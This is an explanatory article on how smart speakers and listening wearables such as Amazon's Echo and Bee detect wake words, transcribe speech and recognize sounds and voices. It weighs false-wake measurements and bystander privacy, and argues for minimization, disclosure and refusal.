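# Ambient audio understanding on consumer devices: how it works, and what such devices should refuse, disclose and discard

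## What listening devices do, and who is affected

Ambient audio understanding is software that interprets the sound around a device, whether or not anyone is speaking to it. Smart speakers, phones, watches, wristbands, pendants and glasses all do some of this. The software may recognize a smoke alarm, transcribe a conversation, summarize a day of talk or answer a question about something a person said last month. The person who owns, wears or set up the device is its user. Anyone else whose voice or activity the microphone can pick up is a bystander, including guests and the people the user lives with.

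Suppose a guest in a kitchen tells her host and a friend that she is waiting for a biopsy result and that her employer doesn't know. The host has an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, on the counter, and the friend is wearing a Bee, an Amazon wristband that transcribes conversation. If the Echo works as Amazon intends, it sends none of this anywhere, because nobody has said "Alexa". The Bee's software turns the conversation into text, and later that evening the friend's phone may show a summary that mentions the biopsy and suggests calling the guest on Thursday. An Apple Watch running Siri Recap, Apple's conversation summarizer, might have produced a vaguer note with no name attached.

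The guest is a bystander to both devices. The host uses the Echo and the friend uses the wristband, so each is a bystander to the other's device. Most people who own one of these products are also bystanders to somebody else's.

### Four functions

The Echo and the wristband have similar microphones. They differ in what the software does with the signal.

The narrowest job is detecting a wake word, a spoken phrase such as "Alexa" that tells a device to start processing a request. The detector outputs a yes or a no. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, an Echo compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, and by default it stores and sends nothing until it finds a match or someone presses a button. Amazon's servers then run a second, more powerful check and end the stream if they don't find the word either. Some false wakes, in which a different sound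 activates the device, still get through.

Sound recognition assigns non-speech sounds a label from a fixed list. Owners can set some Echo models to detect smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass. If the list contains only alarms, the labels reveal almost nothing about the guest, but labels for coughing or crying could reveal a fair amount even if the device transcribes no speech.

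Transcription turns speech into text, and summarizing shortens that text. These are the wristband's main functions, and they let the friend search, copy and forward the guest's news.

The remaining function is answering open questions. Bee's co-founder Maria de Lourdes Zollo, writing for Amazon in January 2026, gave "What commitments have I made that I've lost track of?" as one example of what wearers ask. Bee draws its answers from months of conversations, along with emails, calendar entries and health data. An audio language model, which takes sound as input, can also answer questions about what a transcript leaves out, such as a tone of voice or a running tap. Engineers can list every output of an alarm detector in advance, but they can't do so for a system that answers open questions, because the user chooses the question later, perhaps long after the guest has gone home.

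### From sound to text

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second (16,000 is a common rate for speech). The resulting stream of numbers mixes together sounds such as a guest's voice, a kettle and the echo of the room. A device that is waiting for a particular sound usually writes this stream into an audio buffer, a short stretch of memory. New sound continually overwrites old sound there, so the old sound is lost within seconds unless software copies it elsewhere.

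Sound can be analyzed on the device or in the cloud. On-device processing runs on the speaker, the watch or a phone paired with it. Cloud processing sends the sound, or data derived from it, to a company's servers, which have far more computing power. An Echo uses both. It does the first wake-word check on the device and the rest in Amazon's data centers. Owners of three Echo models could keep their voice commands off those servers until Amazon withdrew the option in 2025. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* reports that, according to Amazon, only a very small minority of them did.

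Where audio is processed doesn't determine how long the data is kept. A phone can hold transcripts for years, and a server can delete audio as soon as it has transcribed it. A transcript is in some ways more revealing than a recording, because it takes up almost no space and anyone with access can search it. If a company deletes the recording of the guest but keeps the transcript, it still has a record of her news.

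### From speakers to wristbands

Amazon began selling the Echo in late 2014, and Google and Apple followed with speakers of their own. People mostly used them as hands-free radios. In a survey that Morris (2018) reported, the commonest requests were for music (70%), the weather (64%) and answers to random questions (53%). Some 72% of owners said they used voice assistants in front of others, while only 29% of people without a speaker felt comfortable doing so. (That is about talking to a device in company, a milder thing than having one transcribe the company.)

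Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) puts smart speaker ownership at 39% of Americans aged 12 and over, or about 112 million people, up from 7% in 2017. Nearly all of that rise came by 2022, and the share then stayed between 34% and 36% through 2025. Half of Edison's 2,050 respondents came from a non-probability sample, so the latest four-point rise may not reflect real growth. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) reports ownership of 35% among adults, based on a February survey. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that shipments of speakers and smart displays, already declining, will fall 6% this year.

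Companies also put microphones in wearable devices. In 2019 Amazon built them into a pair of glasses, the Echo Frames, and a ring, the Echo Loop. Fortune (2019) tried both at the launch. Those products gave people another way to talk to Alexa, whereas the wearables that drew attention from about 2025 take in the conversation around the wearer. Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025, as Oreskovic (2025) reported. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup* listed the competition: OpenAI had just paid $6.5 billion for the hardware startup io, Samsung was considering AI necklaces and earrings, and Apple and Google were working on glasses. Google and Samsung announced audio-first glasses in May 2026, with a launch planned for the fall, according to Next Reality (2026). Apple put conversation summaries on its watch in September.

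Among listening devices, smart glasses have the best-documented sales. Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026) counts 8.7 million pairs shipped worldwide in 2025, 7.4 million of them by Meta. IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped about 2.25 million pairs without displays in the first quarter of 2026 and forecasts 13.6 million for the full year. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts Meta's share of smart glasses at about 84% in the first half of 2026, while IDC puts it at 69% for the first quarter in a ranking that includes makers of display glasses. Meta's choices about indicator lights and default settings therefore affect most people who sit across from someone wearing smart glasses. These figures don't show how often wearers have the microphone on, and they don't cover wristbands or pendants.

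### Amazon's Bee

Bee's first wristband, the Pioneer, cost about $50 and had no camera or display. On October 15, 2026, Amazon launched two successors. The Frontier is a $74.99 silicone band that also clips to clothing. The Eclipse costs $99.99, is about the size of a credit card, and sticks magnetically to the back of a phone. According to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026), the devices are meant to transcribe meetings or everyday conversations and then recommend goals and actions.

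The Frontier has two microphones, one button to turn them on and off, and an LED that shows when it is listening (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*). Wearers can also set the microphones to switch off after a period without sound, such as 10 or 15 minutes, though a busy kitchen may never be quiet for that long.

Amazon says Bee's servers process speech in real time and keep no audio. They do keep transcripts and summaries until the wearer deletes them. Bee also uses these to produce what Zollo calls Daily Insights, covering "trends in how you're feeling, shifts in your relationships". So Bee keeps a guest's words, though not a recording of her voice, and may also generate an assessment of her friendship with the wearer.

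In the talk *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent*, Korshakov (2026), one of Bee's engineers, describes the product as "a microphone that records everything" and estimates that one wearer captures about ten million tokens a year. A token, the unit of text that language models work with, is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 20,000 words a day, or a little over two hours of steady talk. Much of that must be other people's speech. Korshakov thinks a single week is enough to learn virtually everything about a wearer.

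That sensitivity is his reason for the encryption. The key to a wearer's data is stored on the wearer's phone. Before sharing it with Bee's servers, the phone checks which software they are running and whether that software appears in a public log. The servers' copies of the key expire after seven days. The system is meant to prevent anyone at Amazon from reading the data. This is an engineer's account of his own system, and Bee shows its full audit material only to auditors, but the design goes well beyond a promise in a privacy policy. It protects the wearer from Amazon but does much less for the guest, since the wearer can read everything and, as Korshakov points out, export it to other software.

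Earlier documents were less strict. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* reviewed Bee's privacy notice as it stood in September 2025 and found that it allowed Bee to collect voice patterns, health data and location, and that Bee had shared limited data with advertisers. Amazon's October 2026 announcement also promised shopping recommendations based on what Bee learns. TechRadar's *Amazon's new Bee AI device can turn every conversation into a shopping opportunity* objects to this feature most. Rao lists the link to Amazon's store among the extras in an $11.99 monthly subscription.

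### What people gain

There is a good case for these devices, and parts of it are strong. Zollo says many customers first wore Bee to get through meetings and lectures without frantic note-taking, then came to rely on it outside work. This is a seller's account, unsupported by measurements, but the use is easy to believe. Even TechRadar's critic grants that an assistant that recalls an appointment or a promise could save considerable time.

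Listening devices can help people with disabilities take part in everyday life. In *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face*, the attorney Sara Jodka writes that smart glasses can show deaf and hard-of-hearing people live captions of nearby speech, giving them access to conversations that traditional hearing aids cannot. People with memory or attention disabilities can get reminders and step-by-step prompts. She adds that an employer who rejects such a device without assessing the individual request has probably broken US disability law, so a blanket ban is a poor answer to the privacy problem. On the Apple Watch, Sound Recognition alerts wearers to a doorbell or a siren, which Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* describes as particularly useful to deaf people. Voice control also lets a cook with wet hands set a timer.

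These benefits need very different amounts of other people's speech. An alarm detector needs none. Captions need every word, but only until the user has read them. A reminder to call on Thursday needs a name and a day, but not the biopsy. The whole transcript is useful only to a user who wants to ask any question about the past.

### Consent, and three further tests

In the US, the legality of a recording depends first on who agreed to it. The law may require consent from one participant in the conversation (one-party consent) or from every participant (all-party consent). Federal law follows the one-party rule, and by Jodka's count thirteen states are stricter, with exceptions that vary by state. In the kitchen, the friend can be the one consenting party because she is part of the conversation. If she goes out to take a call and leaves the wristband on the table, nobody still in the conversation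 has agreed to the recording.

Recording a guest lawfully can still mean treating them badly, in more than one way. Minimization means capturing, deriving, sending and keeping only what a function needs. Disclosure means telling people, by a signal or in words, that a device is listening and what it does with what it hears. Refusal means that a system declines to answer or act on a request about what it has heard.

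Bee's servers delete the sound the wristband records, which is fairly good minimization, but they keep the full text when a reminder would do. The wristband's disclosure is weak. BGR notes that its green light isn't immediately visible, especially on a wrist, and a guest who sees it still has to know what it means.

Suppose the friend had worn a Limitless pendant instead. Liou's *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording* sets out the company's rules. The pendant's white light must face outward during recording, and the wearer must also tell people about the pendant, get their consent first, and turn it off if anyone declines. A friend who followed those rules would give the guest much better disclosure than the wristband does. But the Limitless app keeps recorded audio, which Bee says it discards. The rules also bind only the wearer, and the pendant will record whether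 or not she has asked for consent. Laptop software can disclose even less, since the transcription app Granola, according to nextpit, shows people nearby no light at all.

The Echo can fail in a different way, by mistaking the name "Alex" for its wake word while the guest is talking. It signals that it is recording, and it may send only a few seconds of sound, but the host can still find the clip in their Alexa history and play it back.

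Refusal matters most for the wristband. Free Bee accounts get 14 days of memory, but paying subscribers can keep more. Suppose the friend asks three months later which of the people she knows have been ill. By then the audio is gone, encryption has kept Amazon out, and the light was on that evening. But if the transcript is still there, Bee could reveal the guest's biopsy unless it refuses to answer.

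## How a device decides to start recording

An Echo on a kitchen counter checks for its wake word about once a second, day and night, and nearly every check is negative. When a check is positive, the speaker starts sending audio to Amazon, even if nobody said "Alexa". The risk to a guest depends on how often these false detections happen and what happens in the few seconds after one.

### From the buffer to the server

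An Echo's audio buffer holds a few seconds of sound, according to TechTarget. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, a set of rules for companies that build Alexa into their own products, describes a wake-word detector that reads the buffer in a loop, a small piece at a time.

Apple's *Hey Siri*, a technical article from 2017, describes how such a detector works. The iPhone cuts sound into frames of about a hundredth of a second and feeds roughly twenty frames at a time to a small neural network, which outputs probabilities for about twenty classes of sound, covering pieces of the phrase "Hey Siri", silence, and all other speech. A fifth of a second is too short to contain the whole phrase, so a further step adds up the evidence over time. At each frame, it compares the scores for two possibilities, that the person is still on the same piece of the phrase or has moved on to the next.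 It keeps the better score and adds the new frame's score to it. A high total means that roughly the right sounds arrived in the right order. "Seriously" can score fairly high because it has similar sounds in a similar order. Consumer Reports' *Smart Speakers That Listen When They Shouldn't* lists it among the mistaken wake words collected from staff and Facebook groups, along with "election" for Alexa.

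The software then compares the total with a threshold. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, found the thresholds for a first-generation Echo by taking full control of the device and decrypting its traffic. Its detector gave every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.57 counted as the wake word. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 was a "near miss", and the speaker neither turned on its light nor sent any audio. During music or a call the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out then. The detector's model took up less than two megabytes, but running it used about half of the processor's time.

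Once a score passes the threshold, the light comes on and the speaker begins to stream. The streamed audio starts slightly before the wake word. Amazon requires 500 milliseconds of earlier sound (8,000 samples), which is about one word at an ordinary talking pace. The device copies this sound from the buffer, and the servers use it to gauge background noise.

If the second check, on Amazon's servers, finds no wake word, the device closes the stream and turns off its light, according to Amazon's *Cloud-Based Wake Word Verification Improves Alexa Wake Word Accuracy*. In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, this took one or two seconds, and by then the Echo had uploaded at least a second or two of speech. If the servers also mistakenly detected a wake word, the upload could easily last 10 seconds or more.

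Apple has since moved more of the checking onto the device. In the version Apple describes for iOS 17, a low-power processor runs a small detector and discards sound that doesn't contain the wake phrase. A larger model on the main processor rechecks the rest. On a phone, another model compares the voice with samples the owner recorded during setup. Other software examines the whole utterance for signs that it wasn't addressed to the phone. For example, "Let's go grab lunch" doesn't have the grammar of a request. On recent hardware, all of these checks run locally, so the phone can catch a false wake without sending audio off the device.

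Some recordings start without a wake word. Follow Up Mode lets an Echo user continue a conversation without repeating "Alexa", and Amazon turns it on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant. While the device listens for a follow-up, the software needs another way to tell a request from a remark to a guest.

### Missed wakes and false wakes

Engineers can make false wakes as rare as they like by raising the threshold, but the device will then ignore more genuine requests. Apple measures false wakes per hour but missed wakes as a share of attempts, so there is no natural point at which the two error rates are equal. Someone has to judge how many accidental recordings to accept so that users repeat themselves less often.

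The two errors also affect different people. A user notices every missed wake and may return the speaker if there are too many. A false wake can record a guest as well as the user, and the guest may never learn of it. A company that tunes its detector to customer complaints will therefore tend to set the threshold lower than guests would choose. Users can't be relied on to warn the people around them. *Accidental Wiretaps* (Barrett and Liccardi, 2021) describes a study whose participants installed an always-on assistant on their phones. They often considered a partner's wishes, but they didn't mention the assistant to co-workers and acquaintances, even some they expected to object.

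Some designs reduce either missed or false wakes without adding many of the other. When a sound scores just below the threshold for "Hey Siri", an iPhone lowers the threshold for a few seconds, because a person who got no response will probably try again. This adds few false wakes because the phone spends so little time in this state. The Apple Watch of 2017 ran its detector only after the wearer raised a wrist, which saved battery and left fewer chances for false wakes.

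A second check helps more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small detector lets through 100 false wakes a month and a larger one rejects 95 of them, leaving five. If the first detector misses 2% of genuine requests and the second misses 3% of the rest, about 5% fail in all, which most users would probably tolerate. The location of the second check matters a great deal to the guest. If it runs on the speaker, sound from only five false wakes leaves the house, whereas a check on a server needs the sound from all 100 before it can reject 95.

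Rare errors take many hours of recordings to measure. Apple's engineers wanted to estimate rates as low as one false wake a week, and at that rate a thousand hours of test recordings would contain about six. They used thousands of hours, including podcasts, and also sampled real activations every week.

### The figures in Garner v. Amazon

The newest false-wake figures appear in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Robert Lasnik issued it in March in Garner v. Amazon, a lawsuit over Alexa recordings in which some wiretap claims about false wakes are still alive. According to the order, an Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, and roughly one decision in a million is a false wake. (A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, hence "about once a second".)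 The expected number is therefore:

2,400,000 decisions × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes per device per month

The plaintiffs' evidence suggested an average of 1 to 3 false wakes per device per month, and hundreds of millions since Alexa's launch. It is reassuring that the two figures agree, but both could come from Amazon's own data, so they may not be independent. Lasnik doesn't specify whether they include false wakes that Amazon's servers later rejected.

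At 2.4 false wakes a month, a device would have about 29 a year, or between 12 and 36 using the plaintiffs' range. A household with three devices would have about 86 a year, or between 36 and 108 using that range. These totals assume that each device has an average rate of false wakes and that the devices make their mistakes separately. Two Echos in one room might both respond to the same remark, so fewer different remarks would be recorded.

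The number of false wakes can vary widely between households. Lasnik observes that a household could have them every day if somebody in it is named Alexa or drives a Lexus. Amazon considered telling the public that false wakes were "very rare" but decided against it, because most people would eventually experience one. That was wise, since if false wakes occur at random at an average of 2.4 a month, about nine devices in ten will have at least one each month.

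The same order also gives a rate of about 1 false wake in every 100 recordings. This is ten thousand times higher than one in a million because it is a share of recordings rather than of all the detector's decisions, nearly all of which are correct decisions to ignore silence, traffic or talk. At 2.4 false wakes a month, the rate implies about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is plausible for a speaker that people use for timers and music. If a household made only 20 requests a month and still had 2.4 false wakes, more than a tenth of its recordings would be accidental, even though the detector would be no worse.

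The guest in the kitchen needs to know how many false wakes to expect per hour of conversation, and neither rate tells her that. An Echo in an empty house makes thousands of correct decisions an hour, which improve the per-decision rate without protecting anybody. If 2.4 false wakes were spread evenly over the month, the chance of one during a two-hour visit would be about 0.7%. But speech causes most false wakes. If they all fell within two hours of talk a day, the chance would be about 8%.

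### Television in a soundproof box

Two teams measured false wakes independently in 2020. Both played recorded speech to a row of smart speakers and watched for their lights.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) tested seven speakers running four assistants by playing them 134 hours of dialogue, more than a million words, from 12 Netflix shows. The speakers sat in a cabinet insulated from outside noise. A camera recorded their lights, a router captured their network traffic, and the team compared both with the recording histories that Amazon and Google show customers. They played everything twice in the US and twice in the UK, then replayed the passages that had caused false wakes, ten more times for most devices.

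The highest rate Dubois and colleagues measured, 0.95 false wakes an hour, is also their most quoted result. It came from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during the teen drama *Riverdale*. They note in their summary that the worst devices averaged 0.40 an hour across all the shows. With the wake word "Alexa", even the worst show produced only 0.38 an hour on the older Echo Dot and 0.18 on the newer one.

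Most false wakes were short. But on the devices with the longest false wakes, half lasted at least 4 seconds, and on Apple's HomePod a tenth lasted 10 seconds or more. The shows averaged 131 words a minute, which is about nine words in 4 seconds and 22 in 10 seconds. The guest could say well within 10 seconds that she is waiting for a biopsy result and that her employer doesn't know.

The mistakes were also hard to predict. Most recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs, even though the sound was the same each time, so a host can't learn which words to avoid. *Narcos* caused the most false wakes per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue, and other triggers involved heavy accents or low voices. Dubois and colleagues infer that false wakes may be more likely for people who don't speak English clearly. This deserves testing with real speakers, because it would mean that the error most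 affects people for whom the devices already work badly.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber. Each speaker had a light sensor taped to it and stood about a meter from a loudspeaker. They played 13 samples of English audio, each 24 hours long: five television series, four news programs, three collections of read speech, and recordings of dinner parties in people's homes. They played each sample twice and replayed every suspected false wake ten times. Two reviewers then confirmed that nobody had said the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander". The dinner parties most resemble the guest's situation, so the table also lists them separately.

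| Wake word | False wakes, all 13 days of audio | Dinner parties only (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 1 |

The dinner parties produced few false wakes for most wake words, partly because people at dinner talk less than people on television. The wake words also ranked differently at dinner, where "Alexa" caused far fewer false wakes than "Amazon" despite causing more overall. The counts are too small to support firm rankings, but they suggest that television is a poor substitute for conversation at home when measuring false wakes.

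For most wake words, the servers wrongly accepted about half of the speaker's false wakes, judging by how long the light stayed on. The Cortana speaker woke by mistake most often, but it was among the least likely to go on recording, because Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of its 197 false wakes outside the dinner recordings.

The same team tried to predict which words would cause false wakes. They counted how many speech sounds must change to turn a word into the wake word, and weighted the changes by type:

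distance = (1.46 × substitutions + 1.30 × deletions + 0.24 × insertions) / number of sounds

The researchers chose the weights that best matched the false wakes they had already found. A fuller version of the measure also adjusts for the particular sounds involved. The low weight on insertions means that extra sounds do little to prevent a match, while missing or altered sounds matter much more. A longer phrase can therefore wake the device if it contains roughly the right sounds in the right order, as "all acts of" does for "Alexa" and "my cereal" does for "Hey Siri". Of the 100 words closest to "Computer" by the fuller measure, 32 woke the speaker. Manufacturers could run this test before choosing a wake word. The researchers also recommend two-word phrases, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort.

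Companies have updated their detectors many times since both studies, and no independent team appears to have published a comparable test. The Garner figures are newer but difficult to reconcile with the tests by Schönherr and colleagues. Those tests used 120 hours of television, equal to four hours a day for a month, which woke the "Alexa" speaker by mistake 31 times over two plays. Even if the servers had rejected half of those activations, the total would be well above the Garner figure of 2.4. Detectors may have improved, and many Echos probably sit in quiet rooms, but there is no way to tell how much of the difference each explains without a new independent measurement.

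### Catching and deleting mistakes

These results support running the second check before upload. Dubois and colleagues recommended this in 2020, noting that companies could already recognize many false wakes once the sound reached their servers. Limited hardware was a fair objection for a first-generation Echo, which already spent half its processor time on the first check, but that objection is weaker now that Apple runs several checks on its own devices. A local check would still miss some false wakes, since Amazon's servers often accepted them too, but it would prevent the device from uploading audio from the ones it caught.

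When a check fails, the company should delete the audio. Amazon tells developers that its servers discard an utterance if they can't find the wake word in it. But "discard" may only mean that they stop processing it, since Schönherr and colleagues found false wakes in the Alexa history, labeled "Audio was not intended for Alexa". If Amazon knows that a recording was a mistake, it shouldn't leave the deletion to the host, because the host may never look at the history and the guest can't delete anything from it.

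It is reasonable to want to keep clips from false wakes, both to show the household what the device recorded and to train a better detector. A log of the time and length of each false wake would mostly serve the first purpose without preserving anyone's words. For training, engineers can use podcasts, paid recordings and clips that users choose to donate. This would probably make training somewhat slower or more expensive, but that seems acceptable to avoid keeping the conversation of people who never addressed the device.

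A host can also change the threshold for an evening. Google has let owners adjust the sensitivity of its speakers since 2020. Schönherr and colleagues propose going further, with a privacy mode that cuts off all cloud functions until somebody says "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa". People would almost never say that by accident, and the host could still turn the assistant back on by voice. Amazon's *Functional Requirements for AVS Products* already requires a physical microphone-off control on every Alexa product, but a speaker with its microphone off can't respond to any voice command.

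### Portland and the Home Mini

In 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. MakeUseOf, citing the television station KIRO 7, reports that Amazon called the circumstances extremely unusual. Amazon said at the time that the Echo mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and then interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message. According to Amazon, the device asked aloud who should receive the message, matched more background talk to a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation, and took another stray word as "right".

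The four errors in a row were more likely than they sound, because they weren't independent. The same conversation, at the same distance from the same microphone, produced all of them. There were also hundreds of millions of false wakes, so even a sequence that follows only one in a hundred million of them should happen a few times.

By Amazon's account the Echo did ask for confirmation, so requiring devices to confirm before sending would not have prevented this. The confirmation has to be harder to give by accident than the request. The device could ask for a tap on the user's phone, or for the wake word again followed by the contact's name, and treat silence or an unclear reply as a no. This would annoy people who send voice messages often. They could turn it off for a few chosen contacts, but it should be the default for everyone else, because a user can't take back a recording that someone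 has played.

Users could start a request on the Google Home Mini by pressing the top of the speaker instead of saying the wake word. In 2017, the touch panel on some early units registered presses that nobody had made, and according to Dubois and colleagues, this caused continuous transmission of audio to Google's servers. Google responded by disabling the touch control. A better wake-word detector would not have prevented this, because a press bypasses the detector.

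Devices therefore need a safeguard that applies regardless of how a recording starts. The simplest is to count recordings. The Garner figures imply that an average Alexa device makes about eight a day, so a speaker that has made several hundred in one morning is almost certainly faulty and should turn off its microphone and alert the owner.

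## Recognizing sounds, activities and people

A wake-word detector checks audio for one phrase. A larger neural network can use the same microphone to recognize a smoke alarm, a running tap, a cough or a particular person's voice without a transcript. Even if the guest in the kitchen had never mentioned her biopsy, software could have logged when she arrived, that she stayed for dinner and that somebody in the room kept coughing.

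### From waveform to alert

Sound-recognition software first turns sound into a kind of picture called a spectrogram. *Ubicoustics* (Laput, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical version. The software takes 960 milliseconds of sound at a time, which is 15,360 samples at 16,000 samples a second. It slides a 25-millisecond window along this segment in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each step. It then groups the frequencies into 64 bands, which are narrower at low pitches, roughly as in human hearing. The resulting grid has 96 columns for time and 64 rows for pitch. A smoke alarm appears in it as a bright dash or two, and a running tap as a smear across most of the rows.

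A type of neural network designed for images then scores the grid from 0 to 1 for each sound on its list. Laput and colleagues started with a network already trained on eight million YouTube videos and tuned it with professional sound effects, which are clean and well labeled. To imitate real homes, they changed the volume, added the echo of different rooms and mixed in background noise. This turned about 55 hours of effects into 480 hours.

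A threshold turns the scores into alerts. In an invented example, a speaker alerts its owner when the smoke-alarm score passes 0.80 in three segments in a row. Burning toast sets off the alarm, and four successive segments score 0.31, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.88. The speaker sends the alert just under four seconds after the first segment began. A blender that scores 0.83 once and then 0.40 doesn't trigger an alert. The same rule wouldn't work for breaking glass, which can be over within one segment, so the software has to send an alert after a single high score, and it makes more mistakes as a result.

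Rare mistakes add up, as they do with false wakes. A day contains 90,000 segments of 960 milliseconds, so a recognizer that sent a false alert for one segment in 10,000 would send nine a day.

### What phones, watches and speakers detect

The newest Apple Watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4, recognize sirens, alarms and doorbells, even when the wearer's iPhone isn't nearby. Apple says the feature is opt-in and does all its processing on the device. It turns on automatically on the watch if the owner has already turned it on for an iPhone. The watch can also identify a song playing nearby by sending Shazam's servers an acoustic signature, a compact description of the music that nobody can turn back into the original sound.

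The iPhone's list is longer and has included running water, a kettle, a door knock, a crying baby, shouting and coughing. Android phones have a similar feature called Sound Notifications. Echo speakers can detect alarms and breaking glass.

### How sounds become claims about a household

The label "water running" describes a tap, so software has to combine sounds, times and places to infer anything about a person. *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022), a review of assisted-living technology, lists the usual evidence: boiling and frying for cooking, cutlery and chewing for eating, and toilet flushes, water use and the washing machine for daily routine. One purpose is to estimate how well a person is coping with housework.

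If the host's speaker kept a log of such labels, it might show a doorbell and a door at 6:50, frying at 7:10, cutlery at 7:40 and the door again at 10:15. Most readers would conclude that somebody came to dinner and left at 10:15, though a courier might have rung at 6:50 and the host might have eaten alone and then taken out the trash. A month of logs would remove much of the doubt. If the same pattern appeared every Thursday, and on one Thursday the door didn't sound again until morning, a reader could infer that the visitor had stayed the night.

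Sounds can also indicate what kind of room a device is in. Laput and colleagues used software to label ten clips from one room, then counted the labels as votes for different kinds of room. A microwave counted for the kitchen, running water for both kitchen and bathroom, and a knock for both office and entrance, while a cough or a barking dog did not count. On recordings from real rooms, this method identified the right kind of room 92% of the time. A wearable could therefore often detect, without location data, that its owner had gone into a bathroom.

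### Accuracy in the laboratory and at home

For Ubicoustics, twelve people made everyday sounds in 50 real rooms, using their own appliances, while seven devices recorded from no more than three meters away. Measured accuracy depended heavily on the test setup.

| Ubicoustics test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sound-effect clips, room known | 93.9% |
| Real rooms, room known, best version chosen with the help of the test recordings | 89.6% |
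| Real rooms, room known, version chosen without that help | 84.8% |
| Real rooms, with sounds the software should ignore making up a fifth of the test | 80.4% |
| Real rooms, room unknown, all 30 sounds possible | 68.4% |

Laput and colleagues consider 80.4% the fairest estimate of accuracy for a device fresh out of the box. People who listened to the same kind of clips scored between 84% and 87%, which wasn't significantly better. The researchers still judged that missing or mislabeling one sound in five was not good enough for a product. A watch, which is close to the sounds of its wearer's hands, reached 84%, while a phone in a pocket reached 76%. The tests mostly used one sound at a time, which makes recognition easier. The kitchen was the hardest of the seven settings.

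Those are results from 2018, and for single sounds. Nicolaou and Efstratiou (2026), in *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities*, report newer results for whole activities. One of their datasets comes from a vacation home where one person lived alone for a week among 13 sets of microphones. The software had to sort ten-second segments from the living room and kitchen into nine classes, including cooking, eating, working and absence. (A system that recognizes activities can generally recognize an empty house as well.)

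Each activity gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For cooking, precision is the share of segments labeled "cooking" that were cooking, and recall is the share of actual cooking that the software labeled as cooking.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average score over the nine classes was 0.80 out of 1. Vacuum cleaning scored 1.00, cooking 0.90, eating 0.81 and dishwashing 0.73. In a related test, longer observation raised accuracy from 70% for single segments to 81% for a majority vote over a whole session, such as one meal.

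All of this training and testing took place in one home. Nicolaou and Efstratiou also had people record themselves at home with a phone on the nearest table while they brushed their teeth, made breakfast, made coffee or tea, or washed dishes. When the researchers trained the software on eight of nine participants and tested it on the ninth, it was right 23% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four activities. On a second group it was right 51% of the time, but washing dishes accounted for 746 of that group's 1,475 segments, so software that always answered "washing dishes" would have scored the same.

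The recordings were poor, there were few participants, and the researchers deliberately used a simple classifier. A larger model would probably do better. Still, the gap between 0.80 in a familiar home and chance in an unfamiliar one is a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure from a single home, since kitchens differ in their pans, floors and echoes. The obvious remedy is to train each device on recordings from its own home, but this reduces privacy. When Nicolaou and Efstratiou's project put microphones in three care homes, people had to listen to the recordings to label them.

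Conversation makes activities much harder to recognize. When speech was moderately louder than the background, the score in the vacation home fell from 0.80 to 0.18, though filtering out the speech before recognition recovered most of the loss. Without that filtering, a recognizer of this kind would perform poorly while guests talked in the kitchen, and might log an evening of conversation as a different activity.

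### Voiceprints

To make a voiceprint, software passes a few seconds of speech through a neural network trained on thousands of speakers. The network outputs an embedding, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Training pushes it to give similar lists to clips of the same person and different lists to clips of different people, so the numbers describe how someone sounds more than what they said. To test whether an eavesdropper could identify speakers, Nicolaou and Efstratiou made each person's voiceprint by averaging the embeddings of five utterances.

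When a new clip arrives, the software computes its embedding and compares it with the stored one, usually by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if each list had only two numbers, a stored voiceprint of (0.6, 0.8) and a new clip of (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96, while a clip of (−0.8, 0.6) would score 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would accept the first clip as the same person and reject the second.

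Researchers often summarize accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold is set so that the software accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one. Guessing gives 50%. For people reading aloud with no background noise, Nicolaou and Efstratiou measured 4.0% on five-second clips and 0.9% on ten-second clips. When the background was louder than the voice, the rates rose to 12% and 15%. With two people talking at once and no other noise, they were 28% and 21%. It is therefore easy to identify who is talking to a smart speaker in a quiet room, but hard to identify who made a remark during a lively dinner.

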